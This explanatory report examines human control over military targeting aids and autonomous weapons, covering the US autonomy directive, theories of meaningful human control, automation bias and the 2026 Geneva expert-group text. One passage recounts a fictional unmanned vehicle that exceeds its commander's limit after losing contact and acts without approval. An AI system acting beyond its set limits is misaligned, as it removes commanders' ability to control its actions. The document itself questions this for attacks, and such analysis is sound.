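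Testers can examine updates more precisely with a "state transition matrix", the directive's term for a table of which operating states a system can move between. A tank weapon might have five states: search, propose, aim, wait and fire. If "aim" can lead only to "wait", and only the gunner's trigger leads from "wait" to "fire", the gun cannot fire without the gunner. An update that lets "aim" lead straight to "fire" changes one entry in the table and makes the weapon autonomous. The directive requires testers to look for new operating states after software changes, and it allows the Pentagon's test office to order new operational tests of the whole system.

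This kind of test would catch a missing trigger step, but it could easily miss a faster display that leaves the gunner too little time, because the five states and the transitions between them stay the same. Only a test with real gunners would reveal the timing problem.

Monitoring after delivery is supposed to detect such problems, but it may not always happen. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, including some for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI, so it doesn't show a breach of the directive. The office that teaches staff about those guidelines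 had filled only three of its ten posts.

A memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. It also calls for legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The task force that coordinates the safety reviews is also behind the $150 million contract for SMASH sights. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible, but much now depends on who decides whether a software update is a material change.

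### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The second Trump administration does not seem to have issued a new directive in its first year or in early 2026. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego still treated the January 2023 text as the Pentagon's core policy (Gallego, 2026). On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update, and the 2023 text was the latest known version.

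In his letter, Gallego warned that a hurried revision could harm American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement. The case for regular updates is also strong, because the software in these weapons can change several times a year and the directive went more than ten years without a major revision. An annual review could close the gap for semi-autonomous weapons or widen the exemptions.

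Congress could set limits in law that a defence secretary could not rewrite. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the bill was still unfinished in mid-November. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

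A more far-reaching proposal concerns software such as Maven. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that just recommends targets can fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Reviewers could then examine the recognition program, the ranking and the approval screen together, including how long a person has to approve each target. They would first have to decide where the chain begins, because weather forecasts and supply records also feed into strike planning.

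## The demand for meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means that people have enough information, time and power over an attack for their control to be real. Many campaigners and some states prefer this standard because it is stricter than the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners developed the idea for autonomous weapons, but it is also a demanding test for targeting aids, because a person's approval is not always enough to meet it.

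### From a British campaign group to Geneva

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper was less clear, describing an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It added that letting the aircraft fire on its own would be "only a small technical step", which the ministry considered legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replies that a human always sets some limits for a weapon's mission, so simply promising human control rules out very little.

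Article 36 listed three requirements for each individual attack:

- Information: the operator and the planners must know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why anyone or anything suggested this particular target.
- Action: an operator must do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

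Nearly every targeting aid meets the second requirement, since a soldier has to press something. The first is much harder to meet. A headset that draws a box around a man without showing why the software picked him does not meet it.

States soon took up the idea. At an early CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, five European states (Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Croatia) insisted that humans must control each attack, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, called for a treaty to require such control and prohibit weapons that operate without it.

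Governments have often preferred other terms to "meaningful human control". Britain's later policy rules out weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, and the expert group in Geneva now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that states agree humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but agree on nothing further. Article 36 (2016) argues that the choice of adjective matters little, because "appropriate", "effective" and "necessary" would all be as vague as "meaningful" until states worked out what the human has to know and do.

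### How much must the person know?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that includes Article 36 staff, proposed a very high standard in 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned, time to deliberate, and a way to call the attack off quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that armies have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a rock cannot be recalled once thrown. Their own version of meaningful human control has three requirements: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and designers and testers make the weapon controllable, while armies train people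 to use it properly.

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate a lack of meaningful human control with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without meaningful control. In their view, a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see does have control. He may have only seconds, and machines supply all his information about the target, but he also knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and uses this knowledge to judge whether to fire.

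The catapult objection is a good one, but existing practice is not always a safe benchmark. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised air-defence systems among the weapons over which humans have meaningful control today, yet they also cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real example of an error for which possibly no human would be responsible. Their think tank, CNAS (2015), told the states in Geneva that it was describing how control works now, and left open whether the states should adopt the concept.

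Later versions have much in common. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing they wrote for the 2016 meeting in Geneva, name four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene
- accountability.

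Some advocates of meaningful human control want armies to build its requirements in before, during and after the use of a weapon. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a shorter test of time, geography and discernment. None of these versions specifies a number of seconds or an error rate, so armies with very different equipment could claim to meet most of them.

### Tracking, tracing and a soldier with two seconds

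In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, proposed a more general account. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, explain that it builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons, and if that way of deciding is their own. Applied to machines, this gives two conditions, known as tracking and tracing:

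- Tracking: the whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands it and their own responsibility for it.

Suppose a soldier is patrolling a village. His headset draws a box labelled "armed" around a man 60 metres away, and the soldier has two seconds to accept or reject the mark. If he accepts, a gun on a nearby vehicle fires at the man.

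The man may be carrying a spade, he may be a policeman, he may be laying down his rifle, or there may be a child behind him. Each would be a reason not to fire. The software responds only to whether the object looks like a weapon, so the other facts can affect the outcome only through the soldier. Two seconds may be enough to notice raised hands in daylight, but they are hardly enough to work out whether a man with a rifle is guarding his animals. The same headset can therefore meet the tracking condition for some reasons and fail it for others.

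An army could measure this by showing soldiers pairs of scenes that differ in one such fact. Suppose they accept 95% of marks on fighters who are about to shoot and 85% of marks on fighters who are surrendering. The surrender then lowers the acceptance rate by only 10 percentage points, though it should lead soldiers to reject the mark. If the second figure fell to 20% when soldiers had ten seconds to decide, the difference would be 75 points, and the army would know how much the extra time helped. Counting rejections alone would not show this, because a soldier who rejected half of all marks at random would look independent even though the surrender had no effect on his decisions.

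Tracing is also difficult here because each person understands only part of the system, and possibly nobody understands enough to foresee a mistake. The soldier knows what the gun will do to the man, but he may not know how often the software mistakes a spade for a rifle. Its developers know the error rate on their test images but have never seen the village. The commander who allowed two seconds may know neither the error rate nor the village. The army could help by giving the commander results from tests in similar villages and having him decide whether soldiers may fire on a mark at all. If the gun then killed a farmer, it would often make more sense to trace the death to the commander's decision than to the soldier's.

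A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If the software identified targets very accurately but nobody in the army understood how, the system would satisfy tracking but not tracing. The reverse would be true if a commander knew that the headset often marked farmers as targets and used it anyway.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each shot. In principle, an autonomous weapon could meet both if it responded to all the relevant reasons and its commander understood it well, although no weapon seems close to that. A soldier with an "accept" button could still fail both. The account therefore poses a problem for both campaigners who object to any machine selecting a human target and armies that cite the button as proof of control.

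### Is a human approval enough?

As with Lavender, defenders of a headset can argue that no attack happens unless a person approves it. The soldier can also see the person being targeted, while the engineers and the commander cannot. Inspectors can check whether a system has an approval step much more easily than they can check whether anyone thinks before approving.

Davidovic answers with the example of a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun. He leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. She makes the final decision, and there would be no charge without her, but what the officer left out is the main explanation for the mistake. Davidovic concludes that human control requires human judgement to be part of the explanation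 of an outcome, and that the power to stop the outcome is not enough.

Her argument concerns AI agents that decide what evidence a commander sees, and it applies only partly to a headset. She accepts that human judgement can reduce the risks of software that only recognises objects. The value of a person's approval depends largely on the evidence they could have used to refuse. A soldier who can see the marked man standing in the open has evidence of his own and can find the "alibi" himself, but if the mark comes from a drone and the man is behind a wall, the soldier is in the prosecutor's position.

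### What a headset adds to control, and what it takes away

For the soldier's approval to amount to control, he would need at least enough time, information from outside the software, an understanding of the software's errors, and the authority to refuse. A headset can help or harm each of these.

| What the soldier needs | How a headset can help | How it can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Time | It finds the man sooner, which leaves longer to look at him | Commanders may expect a faster shot instead |
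| Independent information | Night vision, a drone's video and the positions of friendly soldiers add evidence | The mark can draw his eyes away from everything else, and he may be unable to see what it refers to |
| Understanding of errors | The display can show the age, source and certainty of a mark | A plain box hides all of this, and a software update can change the error rate overnight |
| Authority to refuse | A recording can show that he had a good reason to hold fire | A recording can also show his commanders every correct mark he rejected |

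The aids most clearly improve a soldier's information, especially at night, when he would otherwise see very little. Whether they also give him more time to check depends on his orders. In the toy-block experiment, a correct arrow shortened searches by about ten seconds. If an army let soldiers use half of such a saving for checking, the soldier in the example would have seven seconds to check instead of two.

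Of the requirements for meaningful human control, the authority to refuse depends least on the equipment. If a soldier rejects the headset's mark on a man who then shoots a comrade, the recording will show that the soldier had a warning. If he accepts the mark and the man was a farmer, he can say he followed the system. A soldier who worries about an inquiry therefore has a reason to accept. Commanders can weaken this incentive by protecting soldiers who refuse for good reasons and by praising correct refusals in exercises, where the trainers know which marks are false.

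### Control by a whole chain of command

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argued in 2019 that the debate pays too much attention to the last person involved in an attack. In practice, militaries spread control over many people. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an air strike on a fixed target. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders choose and authorise the target in advance, then the pilot carries out the strike, with machines finding the target and guiding the bomb. The pilot knows only part of the case for attacking, but others know the rest, and each person answers for their own part.

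This is a convincing description of a planned strike, and it shows why a short final decision need not be careless. But the chain adds protection only if somebody in it has checked the facts, and Horowitz and Scharre themselves write that relying on others "does not mean blind trust". The chain behind the Minab strike was long, but apparently nobody in it had the job of looking at a recent image.

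The soldier in the village has even less support from the chain. His commanders approved the patrol and the rules for opening fire, but they did not select the man who just appeared in his display. The soldier may be the only person to judge that man. Commanders can still exercise control in other ways, such as forbidding soldiers to fire on the basis of a mark alone, requiring a second soldier to confirm the mark, or keeping the headset's marks switched off near a market.

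### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command". They argue that it makes little sense to build autonomous machines and then have a human supervise them constantly, because supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up much of the machine's speed. They would instead treat the machine somewhat like a subordinate under "mission command", the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The commander would set the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and stay accountable for the result.

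In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, an unmanned vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues compare this to what an army would expect of a good human subordinate.

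Letting a machine exceed its limits when it loses contact is sensible if the aim is to save a life and an error means a few minutes' delay, but it would be alarming in an attack. The weapon would have the most freedom when nobody could stop it, and a commander's approval afterwards would not help the people it had hit. In an attack, stopping is usually the better default after a lost link. The comparison with a subordinate is also limited, because a human soldier can recognise an unlawful order, refuse it and stand trial for obeying it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines.

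"Command" is more useful as an addition to control than as a replacement. It makes the commander responsible for deciding in advance where soldiers may rely on marks and how much software error is acceptable. But it doesn't give the soldier in the village more time or a better view of the man.

### Does existing law already cover this?

A British foreign office minister, Alistair Burt, said in 2013 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre ask what a further requirement would add if a weapon can already distinguish fighters from civilians and its use is proportionate. They report three answers from supporters of meaningful human control: it would keep someone accountable when the weapon fails, keep moral decisions with humans, and discourage armies from building weapons that could do great harm if they malfunctioned.

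Article 36 gives a more legal answer. The law requires humans to judge each "attack" but sets no clear limit on an attack's size. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour passes through each square kilometre. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes has roughly a one-in-six chance of meeting such a vehicle. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours would meet about 1,000. If an army counted each search as a single attack, its commander would make one legal judgement for each, but would know very little about any particular vehicle when making the second. Requiring human control over individual attacks is meant to prevent armies from stretching the meaning of "attack" in this way.

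The argument from existing law is stronger for targeting aids. Each time the soldier in the village accepts a mark, he decides on a separate attack, so the duty to verify the target already applies. An army that gives soldiers two seconds to check a mark when it could easily give them ten may already be in breach. But courts usually examine such questions after someone has died, if at all. A control standard with actual figures could give the headset's designers a specification to build to.

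### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

A serious objection to human control is that if software made fewer mistakes than people, a rule that kept the decision with people would lead to more deaths. Soldiers are tired and frightened, and they may shoot too early because they fear the other man will shoot first. Software has no life to protect. In the 2022 checkpoint experiment, soldiers often mistook friendly figures for enemies even in a calm laboratory, which shows that human judgement is not a very high standard.

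The case for human control depends partly on what the control is for. Davidovic lists four purposes people have in mind: safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. If safety were the only purpose, a machine that reliably made fewer mistakes than people should be preferred. But Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) also appeal to the dignity of human life, and a lower error rate does not answer that concern. Someone who thinks dignity requires a human decision will accept some additional errors to keep a human deciding, but can fairly be asked how many.

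Even on safety alone, it matters whether errors happen together, as well as how often they happen on average. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each meet one harmless man on the same day. If each soldier has an independent 2% chance of shooting him, about 20 men die, and hardly ever more than 35. Now suppose software halves the average error rate, but all its errors come from a fault that affects every headset on one day in 100. The average falls to 10 deaths a day, but on the day of the fault all 1,000 men die. Real faults would rarely be so complete, but an army that buys the same software for everyone should still test for shared errors as well as measure the average error rate.

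Fear is a reason for better aids, such as remote-controlled guns, as well as for autonomous weapons. An army could also let software block a shot but never order one, so that an attack needs both a person's decision and the software's clearance. Armies could test these options on the same scenes to see which does best at the hard task of telling fighters from civilians, but they have published very few such tests.

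### When the operator could not have done otherwise

Almost every version of meaningful human control includes accountability. But if an army holds an operator accountable without giving him the time or information to judge, he mainly serves as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher whom Davidovic cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the front of a car, he absorbs the damage and protects the rest of the system. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot director in 2003 arguably treated him this way.

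Hepworth and colleagues answer the worry about an accountability gap by pointing out that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. That is true, but a person in that chain may not have the power to prevent a mistake. Roff and Moyes tie accountability to the possibility of timely action. They also want the organisations that produce and run the technology to answer for their part, with responsibility divided fairly among them. On this view, if the soldier in the village had no real chance of noticing that the man was a farmer, most of the responsibility lies with whoever set the two-second limit, accepted the software or sent the soldier out without training on its errors.

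Operators should not always be excused. A soldier who had ten seconds and a clear view of the target but never looked is still at fault, even if he was wearing a headset. A rule of always blaming the designers would encourage other soldiers to stop looking too.

Investigators could tell the two cases apart by replaying the recording. Suppose they show 100 trained soldiers what he saw, mixed with other scenes so that nobody knows which one ended badly, and give them the same two seconds to decide. If 90 of them also accept the mark, punishing him would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next death. If only five accept it, he probably made a mistake that a careful soldier would have avoided. The replay would lack the fear of the real patrol, so investigators should give him some benefit of the doubt. The army could also run this test before it issues the headset, when it can still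 change the time limit.

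## The Geneva text of 2026: who determined the target?

Like campaigners' and philosophers' accounts of human control, the report that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026 is not binding, but 128 states agreed to it, including the United States, Russia and China. Its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system excludes weapons whose specific target a human has determined. Whether the text covers a drone with a target lock, or a gun that fires when a soldier accepts a target that a headset has marked, may therefore depend on who determined the target.

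The group had met for ten days a year since 2024 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. According to a United Nations transcript, he told states the week after the final session that the group had adopted the report on Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch dates the adoption to the early hours of 5 September. Both dates can be right because the chair proposed on the last evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight without formally changing the date. The transcripts are automatic, and single words in them can be wrong.

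### From "identify, select, and engage" to paragraph 25

The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. The ICRC and the Pentagon mention only selecting and engaging. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that the group discussed ICRC wording on these functions in September 2025 and that "identify" was one of the points in dispute.

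Adding "identify" could narrow the definition, because a weapon would then have to be able to perform all three tasks. Suppose an analyst identifies 12 enemy tanks, and a weapon chooses which of them to attack and attacks them. The weapon is autonomous by the ICRC's definition, but its owner could argue that it falls outside the Geneva draft because a human identified the tanks. One reply is that the weapon has to recognise each tank again when it arrives. Another is that the draft covers any weapon that can perform all three tasks, even if a human performed one of them on this occasion.

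The second reply depends on the word "can", which states debated at length in the final week. Britain, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium wanted to keep it. Israel preferred to describe components that operate together "to identify, select and engage", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September.

The December draft also had a subparagraph under which a weapon would still count as autonomous if a human only set the parameters of its targets. Without this subparagraph, an army could program a weapon to attack anything shaped like a tank and say that a human had chosen the targets. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair explained his changes to observers in January.

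By the final week, the subparagraph had a second sentence, which excludes some weapons. The subparagraph is in paragraph 25 of the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The outline below combines the chair's explanation on the last evening with wording that delegates read out or discussed earlier in the week, so the adopted text may be worded differently.

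- **Opening:** the weapon and its technological components are together capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention.
- **25(a), first sentence:** the system still counts if humans set only a range of potential targets or their characteristics.
- **25(a), second sentence:** the system does not count if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.
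- **25(b):** the system still counts if someone uses it in a way that kills nobody.
- **25(c):** the description does not prevent states from agreeing on a different one later.

The chair recorded that a weapon's capability counts, and that the group had considered proposals based on its purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Ireland had called wording about design another loophole, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August.

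The US directive takes intention into account, so it may class a tank gun whose software could choose targets alone as semi-autonomous. Under the Geneva text, the gun's capability brings it within the opening words, and it is covered unless the exclusion in 25(a) applies. The chair's explanation leaves open how easy a capability must be to use to count. A gun whose crew has switched off its automatic mode is surely still capable of firing automatically, but a remote weapon station that would need a new program to choose its own targets probably doesn't have that capability.

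The reference to weapons and components that operate together also matters for headsets. A headset alone cannot attack anyone, but a headset, a drone and the software connecting them might form one system that can. South Africa welcomed the wording because it also covers functions that a wider set of systems performs jointly. An inspector applying it would have to examine the whole network, where the human's role might change.

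States also argued over adding "with lethal force" to the opening, which Greece, Israel and South Korea supported. Belgium feared that this would exclude weapons that aren't inherently lethal, and Belgium and Norway could accept "force" alone. A gun that shoots down small drones shows the difficulty, since it may never kill anyone in normal use but could easily kill a person if aimed at one.

### One convoy, or any enemy vehicle

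Norway gave the clearest account of what the exclusion covers, after long talks with other delegations during a break.

| What the human has determined | Does the weapon count as autonomous, on Norway's reading? |
|---|---|
| One enemy vehicle with a particular number plate | No |
| That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road | No |
| Enemy fighters A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield | Yes |
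| Enemy vehicles in general | Yes |

A convoy qualifies because its members are in the same place at the same time, even if nobody has singled out each tank. "Enemy vehicle" is a characteristic that objects anywhere may share, so the weapon has to select which ones to attack.

The chair gave a similar explanation on the last evening. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a specific group, such as a particular formation, is one the attackers "have themselves determined", not a category from which the system chooses.

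The two accounts may differ on fighters A, B and C. Norway would count the weapon as autonomous even though a human chose each fighter individually, which is a more exact choice than pointing at a convoy. The chair did not say that members of a group must be close together, so under his explanation the weapon might not count as autonomous. Norway's stricter reading makes some sense, because a weapon that searches several places for different people has more chances to find the wrong ones. But an army could avoid that classification by sending a separate weapon after each fighter.

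The ICRC and several states wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the first wording might let the system pick individual targets within a broader category, while the second means that a human has determined each one. Panama and Colombia agreed, and New Zealand thought the change could help. Spain opposed it, and South Korea was ready to accept the chair's version, "specific group of targets", which the chair was still using on the last evening.

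The order matters if a group contains something the attacker did not notice. Suppose a convoy has ten trucks, and each has an independent 5% chance of being a civilian vehicle that has joined the road behind the soldiers. The chance that at least one is civilian is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A person who only has to determine the convoy can point at the leading vehicle and leave the rest to the software, whereas determining each truck requires looking at all ten. The duty to verify targets applies in both cases, but only the ICRC's wording would have made a check of every truck part of the definition.

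A convoy can also stop being a group if its tanks scatter into a forest before the weapon arrives. The weapon then has to look for enemy tanks in the area, some of which may never have been in the convoy. On Norway's reading, the original choice no longer identifies the tanks because they are no longer together in space and time.

The human who chooses the target need not be the one who fires. The US directive refers only to an operator, while the Geneva exclusion also covers people who plan an attack or decide on it. This is sensible for a cruise missile, because planners may have chosen its target days earlier. But it also means the person who determined the target may know nothing about what has happened there since.

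### Does the human also have to determine when?

Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if humans had determined the moment and circumstances of the attack as well as its target. Ireland supported this condition, arguing that without it the exclusion would be a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon operates.

Suppose, for illustration, that each minute brings a 2% chance of a change that would make the attack unlawful, such as a bus full of civilians stopping beside the target. If a drone strikes after 20 seconds, the chance that such a change has occurred is about 0.7%. After ten minutes it is about 18%, and after three hours about 97%. A human determined the target in all three cases, so without a condition on time the exclusion would treat them alike.

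The chair proposed adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. Other delegations then offered alternatives.

| Condition in addition to the target | States that proposed or supported it |
|---|---|
| The circumstances of the engagement | Britain, Norway, Denmark |
| The timing of the attack | United States, Japan |
| Taking account of the anticipated circumstances | Singapore, South Korea |
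| The moment, as something states may consider but need not | China, which otherwise preferred no condition |
| No reference to the moment | Israel |

Israel argued that the essential question is who determines the target. In its view, a human who determines the target has already made the critical judgement, and the exact moment of the strike is not essential. This argument is persuasive for a missile that flies towards a tank for a few seconds, but much weaker for a weapon that waits for hours, because the judgement about civilian harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes.

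China objected that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know in advance exactly when they will activate. If the exclusion required operators to determine that moment, the definition would cover many weapons that China does not regard as autonomous. The argument works for a mine laid for one known ship. A mine laid for any passing ship has no specific target, so the exclusion would not cover it even without a condition on time.

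Singapore's objection was more practical. To "determine" something suggests direct control over it, and nobody controls the weather or what an enemy will do. A state can only set limits and plan for what it expects, so Singapore suggested that the attackers should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". Attackers could satisfy this condition on paper with very little thought, but it would at least have connected the exclusion to planners' existing legal duty to consider what they can foresee.

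Belgium feared that an addition would let an army exclude an autonomous weapon from the definition by setting the target and the timing in advance. An extra condition should make this harder, since fewer weapons can meet two conditions than one. Belgium's concern applies better to the exclusion itself, which removes a weapon from the definition because of something a human did before the weapon began to operate.

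Japan was open to mentioning circumstances, but pointed out that later paragraphs of the draft already dealt with them. But those paragraphs concern autonomous weapons, so they would not apply to a weapon covered by the exclusion. New Zealand saw this problem and asked states to read the exclusion narrowly, without implying that excluded weapons were free of otherwise relevant safeguards.

When the chair explained the exclusion on the last evening, he mentioned neither timing nor circumstances. The group may therefore have dropped the extra condition, though he did not say so.

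### If a machine suggested the target

The chair's explanation does not settle whether a person who accepts a machine's suggestion has determined the target. The question does not arise for many aids, because they cannot carry out a whole attack by themselves and so fall outside the opening words of paragraph 25. This is true of a system whose gun cannot fire without its operator. It is also true of Lavender, which is a list on a screen, unless someone connects it to weapons.

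The question matters for systems that could attack alone but whose crews approve each target. Patriot, which has an automatic mode, is one example. The gun linked to a soldier's headset in the village would be another if it could also fire without him. Such a system has the capability that the chair described, so it falls outside the definition only if the human who pressed the button had determined the target.

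On a formal reading, approving a strike is enough to determine the target. The exclusion refers to personnel "deciding upon" an attack, and someone who approves a strike has decided on it in the ordinary sense. This reading also covers fighter pilots, who often attack aircraft they know only from their instruments. If relying on a machine's information meant that they had not determined the target, many ordinary weapons could count as autonomous.

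The chair's words also allow a stricter reading. They require a group that the attackers "have themselves determined", which suggests more than agreeing with a choice software has already made. Singapore's remark about the word "determine" supports this reading too, although Singapore made it for another purpose. A soldier who sees a box around a man behind a wall and has two seconds to decide has little control over who becomes the target.

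The formal reading would also make the definition easy to avoid. If software proposed 600 targets in an hour and an officer approved them all, spending six seconds on each, the weapon would fall outside the definition and would not be subject to any limits on the area, duration and number of attacks.

Approving a whole list at once raises the same problem. An officer might press a button to accept 50 vehicles that software has ranked as likely tanks. If the vehicles are scattered across a province, they fairly clearly aren't one group in space and time, as Norway's reading requires. If all 50 stand in the same depot, they could be a specific group, but it would still matter whether the officer chose to attack the depot or merely accepted the software's ranking.

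Under a workable middle position, whether a person determined the target would depend on what they knew about it apart from the suggestion. On this view, a gunner who looks at five marked vehicles through his own sight and picks one has determined the target, even though software found all five. An officer who compares a proposed building with a recent image and approves it has also determined the target. An officer who sees only a name and a score has not, because he has no independent basis for preferring that target to another.

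This reading fits the chair's explanation better than the formal reading does, but states may well prefer the formal reading in practice. They will classify their own weapons, the text is not binding, and no court or inspectorate exists to correct them. The law of armed conflict applies under either reading.

### Human judgement, automation bias and what the group cut

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. States were to place autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, and a human had to assess the legal obligations. States were also to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The weapon was not to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for example by learning during the operation. States were to make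 sure they could deactivate the weapon in time, or that it could disable itself.

According to the chair's summary, the final report still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. One delegation had defended this requirement, arguing that someone must be legally responsible if a weapon commits a war crime (United Nations transcript). But Human Rights Watch calls the result significantly watered down and blames Russia and the United States, among others.

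| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if a weapon cannot comply with humanitarian law | No such paragraph in the last full draft |
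| Understanding | States should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects | A weapon's use and anticipated effects can be understood |

Human Rights Watch adds that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The last two are important for software because a commander who cannot find out why a system chose a target will struggle to correct the system after a mistake.

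The chair explained some of the changes to the last full draft on 3 September, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer used "shall", which some delegations rejected as treaty language, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened existing duties. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this.

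The chair's reason for changing "understood" to "can be understood" was that nobody can guarantee that a person understands something. That is true, but an army can test its operators and keep those who fail away from the weapon. This small change matters because an army that only has to make understanding possible might meet the requirement with a good manual, even if the soldier never reads it.

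The December draft included a separate line under which states were to prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible. This provision probably survived in some form, since Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias in the draft of 3 September and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions.

People follow a machine's wrong suggestions mainly when the machine advises them and they approve the attack. On the formal reading of "determined", their approval takes the weapon outside the definition, so the provision's measures against automation bias would not apply. The measures would still cover people who supervise an autonomous weapon or decide whether to activate it. To help a soldier with a headset or an officer reading a list of targets, states would have to extend the measures to decision support.

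States also still disagree about what "control" means in practice. On the last evening, Türkiye recorded its view that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It added that states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, including Türkiye, should apply the text only as far as their own obligations go. Türkiye also opposed any duty to share source code or training data. The definition is based on what a weapon can do, which other states would find hard to check without access to either.

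### What states wanted next

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse its text and decide by consensus how to continue. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The United States told the group on 3 September that the draft gave a sufficiently robust basis for further work and dealt well with the need for both prohibitions and regulation. Its remaining concern was that the text should accurately distinguish existing law from other commitments, partly because states belong to different treaties. This is a reasonable request from a state that has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it also gave the United States grounds to weaken provisions that went beyond the law it recognises.

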